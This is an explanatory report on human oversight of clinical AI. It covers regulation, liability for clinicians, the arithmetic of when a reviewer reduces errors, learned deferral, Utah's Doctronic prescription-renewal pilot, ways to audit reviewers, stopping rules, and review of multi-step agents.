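These duties don't apply yet. In July, the EU postponed the deadline for high-risk systems, which *The EU AI Act* and other recent guides give as August 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, which generally includes medical devices. Much diagnostic software could therefore run for almost two more years before anyone can enforce these oversight rules, though medical device law still applies. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready.

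The American test determines whether the FDA regulates a product at all. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, decision support for health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
- it displays or analyzes medical information;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional about a patient's care;
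- it lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the fourth condition, a developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, how it reaches a recommendation, what data it uses and how well it performed in testing. Software for time-critical decisions is unlikely to qualify because the clinician wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Regulators rarely treat the reviewer's time as part of the safety case, as the FDA does here.

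The 2026 version is also more permissive. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician then doesn't have to choose from a list and can accept the recommendation with one click.

If the kidney warning from the start of the report displays the patient's drugs, the blood test and its date, the physician can see that the test is eight months old, which she can't do if it shows only "high risk". The fourth condition separates these two designs well. But it concerns what a physician could do with the software, so a product can meet it even if no user ever opens the explanation. An LLM can also write a persuasive reason for a wrong answer.

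### Who takes the blame

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that relying on clinicians' approval shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Their example is an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The consequences of her decision are lopsided:

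| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the warning | The patient gets an early diagnosis | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy |
| She overrides it | The diagnosis is late, and she may be liable | The patient avoids a biopsy, but she has to document and justify her decision |

A biopsy that finds nothing rarely leads to a lawsuit. So even a doctor who trusts her own judgment has a reason to accept the warning, which makes her review less likely to catch the errors it is meant to catch. Toro-Tobon's team concludes that patients can't depend on this review as a failsafe.

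Experiments with members of the public acting as jurors suggest that doctors' fear of liability is reasonable. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) found that a doctor could reduce the risk of blame by accepting AI advice to give standard care, but that rejecting AI advice to give nonstandard care offered no similar protection.

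These participants read short summaries, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. A more important limitation, which also applies to real courts, is that juries see only the cases that went badly. The Swedish radiologists declined to recall 301 women whom the AI had flagged. Most of these women were probably healthy, and a jury will never hear about those correct decisions, though it may hear about a wrong one. Evidence of how often the AI raises false alarms would therefore help a jury judge whether ignoring a flag was careless.

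Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, calls this problem a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator instead protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, even with little control over what happened.

The term fits a clinician whose hospital gives her a tool she can't inspect and too little time to check its output. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) notes that clinicians remain exposed to legal claims while manufacturers often disclaim liability. A legal expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared relying on the physician to sending every player off a soccer field except the goalie. The term fits Cigna's medical directors less well,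 since Cigna employed them to sign denials and the lawsuit names the company.

Abulibdeh and colleagues call the human in the loop symbolic reassurance, partly because clinicians lack time. They also argue that AI can spread existing inequalities much faster and more widely than a single prejudiced doctor could, and that a lone reviewer can't see harm that falls on patients with particular combinations of traits, such as older women from one ethnic minority.

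If a tool made a serious error for 2% of patients overall but 8% of a small group, a doctor who saw five patients from that group each month would see at most about five of the group's errors a year, scattered among errors affecting other patients. She could check every case carefully and still miss the pattern. A hospital that combined the records of 50 such doctors would have about 240 of the group's errors to study.

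Abulibdeh's team proposes that clinicians treat AI output as one input to a discussion, that communities have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. Shifting liability is the most practical proposal because it gives the people who buy and build the software a financial reason to test it. Treating AI output as one input would do little for a doctor who has no time for a discussion.

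European law has moved partway toward the third proposal. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, explain that the AI Act sets duties but doesn't compensate anyone for harm. The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, so a patient doesn't have to prove negligence but still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A court can sometimes presume a defect if the company withholds evidence. The directive doesn't help if sound software causes harm because a hospital used it without training its staff, so patients harmed that way depend on national law. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make negligence claims easier, but its 2025 work program listed the proposal for withdrawal.

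### The case for keeping a responsible clinician

When a developer, a hospital and a doctor share responsibility, each can blame the others, and the patient may struggle to get an answer. A named clinician can explain a decision, change it and answer for it to a professional regulator. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK interview study, most participants agreed that clinicians should ultimately be responsible for what happens to patients, but they disagreed about how much responsibility developers and hospitals should share. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026) notes that patients want physicians to oversee AI, while clinicians want protection from liability for its mistakes. Both wishes are reasonable, and the law could satisfy them by holding clinicians responsible only for what they can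 control.

The clinician may also know things that nobody else in the system does. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists in legal cases, supports human sign-off partly because of clinicians' judgment and knowledge of context. Price's *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) explains that a national regulator can check whether a product works and a hospital can check whether it works locally, but someone still has to decide whether it suits the individual patient, as the Nevada nurse did after noticing the dialysis catheter.

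The same person need not be responsible for everything else. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for limitations and updates, hospitals for local testing and training, and clinicians for interpretation for the individual patient. Madeira's team similarly divides responsibility according to who had control and could have prevented the harm. If a sepsis model gets worse after an update, the developer and hospital are the ones who can find out. If a nurse gives a large volume of fluid despite a visible dialysis catheter, she could have prevented the harm, unless her manager ordered her to go ahead.

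Madeira's team also wants clinicians to record their reasons in high-stakes cases, whether they follow the AI or override it. The rule needs to cover both, because if only overrides required a reason, disagreeing would take more work than agreeing. The writing would take time, so it makes sense only for decisions as serious as a compulsory admission to a psychiatric ward.

In the short term, Price similarly advises giving clinicians clear, limited roles and supporting them with training and monitoring. In the long term, The Regulatory Review reports, he wants regulators to evaluate AI that can work without constant supervision by clinicians, particularly for places with few clinicians. The experiments in which AI alone outscored doctors using it make this more plausible, though *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cautions that such studies don't reflect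 all of clinical practice.

Removing the clinician from a decision would also remove the person who now takes the blame for it. The maker of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, accepted liability for the system's readings, and Utah is testing AI renewal of some prescriptions. A company that wants its software to act alone should have to show that it works without a reviewer, and accept liability when it fails. If the company insists on a doctor's signature for legal protection, it should have to show that the doctor has enough time to review the software's decisions and disagree with them.

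## How to specify and test the human role

A doctor's signature shows that she approved a decision, but not that she could have changed it. To find out whether she could, a hospital can write down what she is supposed to do before it installs the software, and then test whether she can do it.

### Writing the role down

A clinic that wants physicians to review the kidney warning about ibuprofen could start with one page:

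| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to prescribe ibuprofen despite the warning |
| Person | The physician writing the prescription |
| Information | The patient's drugs, the kidney test and its date, and how often such warnings are right |
| Time | Two minutes, during the appointment |
| Powers | Change the order, request a new test or dismiss the warning without asking a manager |
| Fallback | A pharmacist checks orders for high-risk drugs when the software is down |
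| Measure | Catch rate and wrongful override rate, from regular audits |

The fallback for a software failure is easy to forget. If the software stops working, physicians who are used to its warnings may assume an order is safe because no warning appears.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also recommends that the hospital name a clinical owner, list prohibited uses and decide in advance which changes require a new assessment. Its examples include new devices, different patients and a redesigned workflow. A redesigned workflow can change the reviewer's job even if the model stays the same.

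The npj Digital Medicine commentary that set out the four conditions for meaningful oversight also covers when to apply them. Duke Health says its framework runs from procurement and deployment through monitoring to decommissioning. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* instead divides oversight by the kind of decision people are making, into design, clinical, governance and learning loops.

The two overlap, but each covers a stage the other leaves out. AMIA starts earlier, with clinicians and patients helping to design the tool. A hospital that first thinks about its reviewers at procurement may find that the vendor has already decided what they will see. The commentary's framework continues until the hospital retires the tool, by which time some staff may never have done the work without it.

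The commentary and AMIA also differ on what a reviewer needs. Time is one of the commentary's four conditions but isn't among AMIA's minimum requirements. AMIA asks for drug-style labels with indications and contraindications, and wants people, not just a second AI, to review a system's explanations. It also wants federal rules instead of rules that vary by state.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

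AMIA doesn't specify how good a reviewer has to be, and *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a preprint, calls the existing measures of effective oversight immature. Three numbers give a hospital somewhere to start:

- *e*, the share of AI outputs that are wrong;
- *d*, the catch rate;
- *o*, the wrongful override rate.

Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong (e). She corrects 60% of the wrong outputs (d) and changes 3% of the right ones for the worse (o). On average, she corrects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and introduces 28.5 new errors among the 950 right ones, so the total falls from 50 errors to 48.5. At two minutes per output, the review takes about 33 hours and removes a net 1.5 errors.

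In general, the error rate after review is e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × o. This is lower than e only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × o

The left side is the share of outputs she corrects, and the right side is the share she makes wrong. The table holds her catch rate at 60% and her wrongful override rate at 3% while the software changes.

| AI error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review | Catch rate needed to break even |
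|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 12% |
| 10% | 100 | 67 | 27% |
| 5% | 50 | 48.5 | 57% |
| 1% | 10 | 33.7 | Impossible |

At an AI error rate of 1%, even a reviewer who caught every AI error would leave 29.7 errors, all of which she introduced herself. Her skill is unchanged, but more accurate software gives her more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. If she caught 60% of the AI's errors at that rate, she would have to spoil fewer than about 0.6% of its right outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

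The rates at which reviewers catch errors and override right answers will change as the software changes. Someone who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for them, which lowers her catch rate, but she may also override fewer right answers. A hospital should therefore measure both rates again after a major update. The catch rate also varies by task. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught only about a third of the planted errors. With that catch rate and an AI error rate of 5%, a reviewer would have to override fewer than 1.8% of the right answers to reduce the total number of errors.

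### When some errors do more harm

The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful. To drop this assumption, multiply each side by the average harm of the errors it counts:

e × d × harm per caught error > (1 − e) × o × harm per wrongful override

In the last row of the table, review raises the number of errors from 10 to 33.7, because the reviewer catches 6 AI errors but introduces 29.7 of her own. If each AI error would have sent a patient to hospital, while each of hers delays a prescription by a day, the review is probably still worth having. It breaks even when each error she catches would have done about five times as much harm as a wrongful override (29.7 ÷ 6).

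Review can also do net harm if the reviewer's errors are more harmful than the AI's. With an AI error rate of 5%, the reviewer prevents 30 errors and causes 28.5. If the errors she causes are twice as harmful as those she prevents, for example because she withholds urgent treatment, she does nearly twice as much harm as she prevents.

A reviewer can also have a good catch rate and still miss most of the dangerous errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 AI errors are trivial and 10 are dangerous. A reviewer who corrects 29 trivial errors and one dangerous one has a catch rate of 60%, but nine of the ten dangerous errors still reach patients. The hospital should measure the catch rate for dangerous errors separately.

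### Letting an algorithm choose the cases

In learned deferral, an algorithm uses the AI's score for each case to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or defer to a clinician. The algorithm learns from past cases in which researchers know the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct answer. One argument for this design is that clinicians can't overturn a correct AI answer in a case they never review.

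In this invented example, an AI gives each of 1,000 scans a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of disease:

| AI score | Scans | AI errors | Clinician errors | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 7 | 21 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 60 | 30 | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 8 | AI |

The AI alone makes 72 errors and clinicians alone make 59. Together they make 42 (7 + 30 + 5), and clinicians read only 200 scans. Learned deferral sends a case to a clinician only where clinicians have done better than the AI. It does not send every uncertain case, because a scan the AI is uncertain about may be even harder for the clinician.

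Google researchers and colleagues published the best-known system of this kind, CoDoC, in Nature Medicine in 2023. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI products the researchers tried.

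These were simulations on old cases, so the clinicians had made their decisions while reading every case. They may behave differently if they receive only the hard cases, as radiologists may have done in the Spanish screening study, where recalls rose.

Another weakness of deferral is that nobody reviews a case when the AI is confidently wrong. For the prostate MRI tool, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* proposes that staff send a scan to a radiologist if the image is poor or the AI's result doesn't match it, and record why. That could catch some confident mistakes, but only if somebody looks at the scan, which uses up part of the time saved. A quicker safeguard is for a clinician to read a random sample of the cases the AI decided.

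### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing software from a company called Doctronic that decides which prescription renewals need a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the intended process:

1. A patient confirms that she is in Utah and pays $4.
2. The software reviews her prescription history and asks clinical questions.
3. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

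The software may renew only about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The list excludes injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD, and Utah also bars controlled substances. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

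There is a reasonable case for trying AI-driven prescription renewals. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that nobody pays prescribers for the renewals patients request by email, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time. A doctor who approves these requests at the end of a long day may not be checking very carefully either.

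The pilot has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorize every renewal. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* refers to the first 250 patients. The difference matters because if 250 patients each renewed one of the 192 drugs on the list, physicians would review an average of 1.3 renewals per drug.

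### The first results from Utah

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months as percentages, which work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Passed the case to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
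| Passed the case to a physician | Thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most for safety. If the software worked alone, those patients would get their drugs without the information a physician wanted. Not all 65 are necessarily errors, because doctors differ in how many tests they ask for. The State of Utah's slide deck *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most.

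The evidence is still thin. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI never asked about a new rash, the physician would have no reason to object. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, a clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

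A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, has a stricter published standard. The Utah Department of Commerce lets Legion move to the next phase only if physicians agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions. Doctronic's 91% agreement on renewals would not meet that standard, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

The harshest criticism came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which in April asked for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic program. The board had learned about the program only after the state signed the agreement. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Checking whether each renewal matches the existing prescription wouldn't reveal this, because the existing prescription is itself the outdated treatment. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still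 reviewing every case.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the pilot began (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Doctronic instead had its own study of 500 telehealth visits, which nobody had independently reviewed. The study compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians, but deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug is a different task.

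The contract also raises doubts about who will be responsible later. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agrees not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and doesn't deal with the patient. The patient therefore couldn't tell from the clinician's name on the prescription whether a doctor had looked at it. Patients can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance, but Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

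Utah has since started an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and changed the terms to clarify liability. It is also considering about 40 proposals for other pilots. The agreement with Doctronic runs for 12 months from October 2025, and the state can extend it once for up to 12 more months.

### What 250 correct cases prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. A higher error rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20, so 1.2% is the upper 95% bound. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases.)

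That is useful, but an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. A test that finds no errors also provides little evidence about rare, serious harm. If one renewal in 1,000 caused such harm, a sample of 250 would still include no harmful cases 78% of the time.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
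| More than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The bound also applies only to errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%, or about 3.6% if they catch a third. Reviewing more cases would not reveal a kind of error that they always miss.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the first 250, so it doesn't cover a drug that those patients weren't taking or a new version of the software. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. A clinic that doesn't repeat the count after a major update is relying on evidence about the old version.

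Legion's standard allows a few disagreements. Four disagreements in 250 cases would mean 98.4% agreement and an upper bound of about 3.6% on the true disagreement rate. Agreement in the next 1,000 cases must exceed 99%. Nine disagreements in those cases would lower the bound to about 1.6%. But physicians review those 1,000 cases afterward, so a patient may take the drug before anyone notices a mistake.

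### Testing the reviewers

A hospital can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from ordinary records, because it doesn't know which errors the reviewer missed. It can measure the rate by planting test cases with known errors among the real ones. Reviewers should know that there will be test cases but not which ones they are. The hospital should use invented patients for these cases or keep the results from affecting care, so that a missed error can't hurt anybody.

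A handful of planted errors is too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate reliably. If she catches 12 of 20, her measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A hospital may therefore need to pool results for a department before it can draw any conclusion. Pooling is also fairer to individual reviewers, who could otherwise be disciplined over two or three unlucky cases.

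Planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, including omissions. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

Many hospitals will be tempted to track only how often reviewers override the AI, since the software can count this automatically. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, include override frequency among the things to monitor. It can show that something has changed, but not whether the reviewer is any good. Take two reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong:

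| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 30 | 10 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 28 | 48 |
| Total overrides | 58 | 58 |
| Errors after review | 48 | 88 |

Both override 5.8% of outputs, but B leaves 40 more errors than A does. To tell them apart, the hospital has to check how many overrides were right. It also has to check a random sample of accepted outputs, because they include the missed errors. Penda's "left in red" rate has the same limitation.

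The auditor should judge each case without knowing what the AI or the reviewer decided. If she knows that they agreed, she may agree too and repeat their mistakes.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, but officials who have publicly backed a program may be slow to do so. A stopping rule, written before anybody has a result to defend, sets the number of errors that will trigger a pause.

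Suppose a hospital will accept serious errors in 1% of outputs and audits a random 200 a month. It expects about two serious errors. If it pauses the software whenever it finds six or more, then:

- if the true rate is 1%, it has a 1.6% chance of a needless pause each month, or about 18% over a year;
- if the rate has risen to 4%, it has an 81% chance of pausing in the first month.

With a lower limit, the clinic would detect trouble sooner but have more needless pauses. The right limit depends on how harmful the errors are and how well the clinic can work without the software. A death or severe injury should lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the monthly count.

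Hospitals have no agreed limits to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists which measurements should trigger action as an open research question. Each hospital will have to choose its own limits and revise them.

Someone also needs the authority to use them. In Utah, the Medical Licensing Board could only recommend a suspension. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes letting a named person outside the deployment team trigger a formal review. This is sensible because people who have spent a year introducing a tool are badly placed to decide that it has failed.

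### Reviewing an agent that takes several steps

Doctronic describes its product as a "multi-agent" system, meaning that several AI components divide up the work. In such systems, one component's error can become the next one's input. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* that these errors can spread until nobody can trace the harm to a single component.

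Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A reviewer who sees only the last step may have little chance of finding an earlier error. Suppose an agent opens the wrong Maria Lopez's record, correctly notices that that patient's blood test is overdue, orders the test and writes a polite text message. The message looks fine because the only mistake was opening the wrong record.

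The reviewer therefore needs to see:

- what the agent was trying to do, and for which patient;
- the records it used, with their dates;
- what it has already done, and what it will do next;
- any step that failed, or where it had to guess;
- which actions she can still reverse.

Xie and colleagues recommend recording the messages between components in ordinary language, so people can read them afterward. A complete log helps an investigator, but a nurse with 30 patients won't read four pages for each one. She needs a short summary that links to the log and the original records. If the agent writes the summary, it may repeat its mistake, so ordinary software should copy the patient's name, the dates and the actions directly from the record.

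Dinc and Ardic want a clinician to approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them. The agent can look up a guideline without her approval, but it should wait for her before sending a prescription to a pharmacy. If she had to approve every step, she would probably start clicking through them. If the agent instead stops once, before the first action she can't easily undo, she can check the patient's identity, the evidence and the plan together.

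Even this takes staff time. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, 25 German clinicians expected agents to reduce routine paperwork but add monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions. A clinic can test these expectations by timing the reviews during a trial period. If an agent handles 200 requests a day and each takes 90 seconds to approve, approvals will take five hours of a qualified person's time every day.
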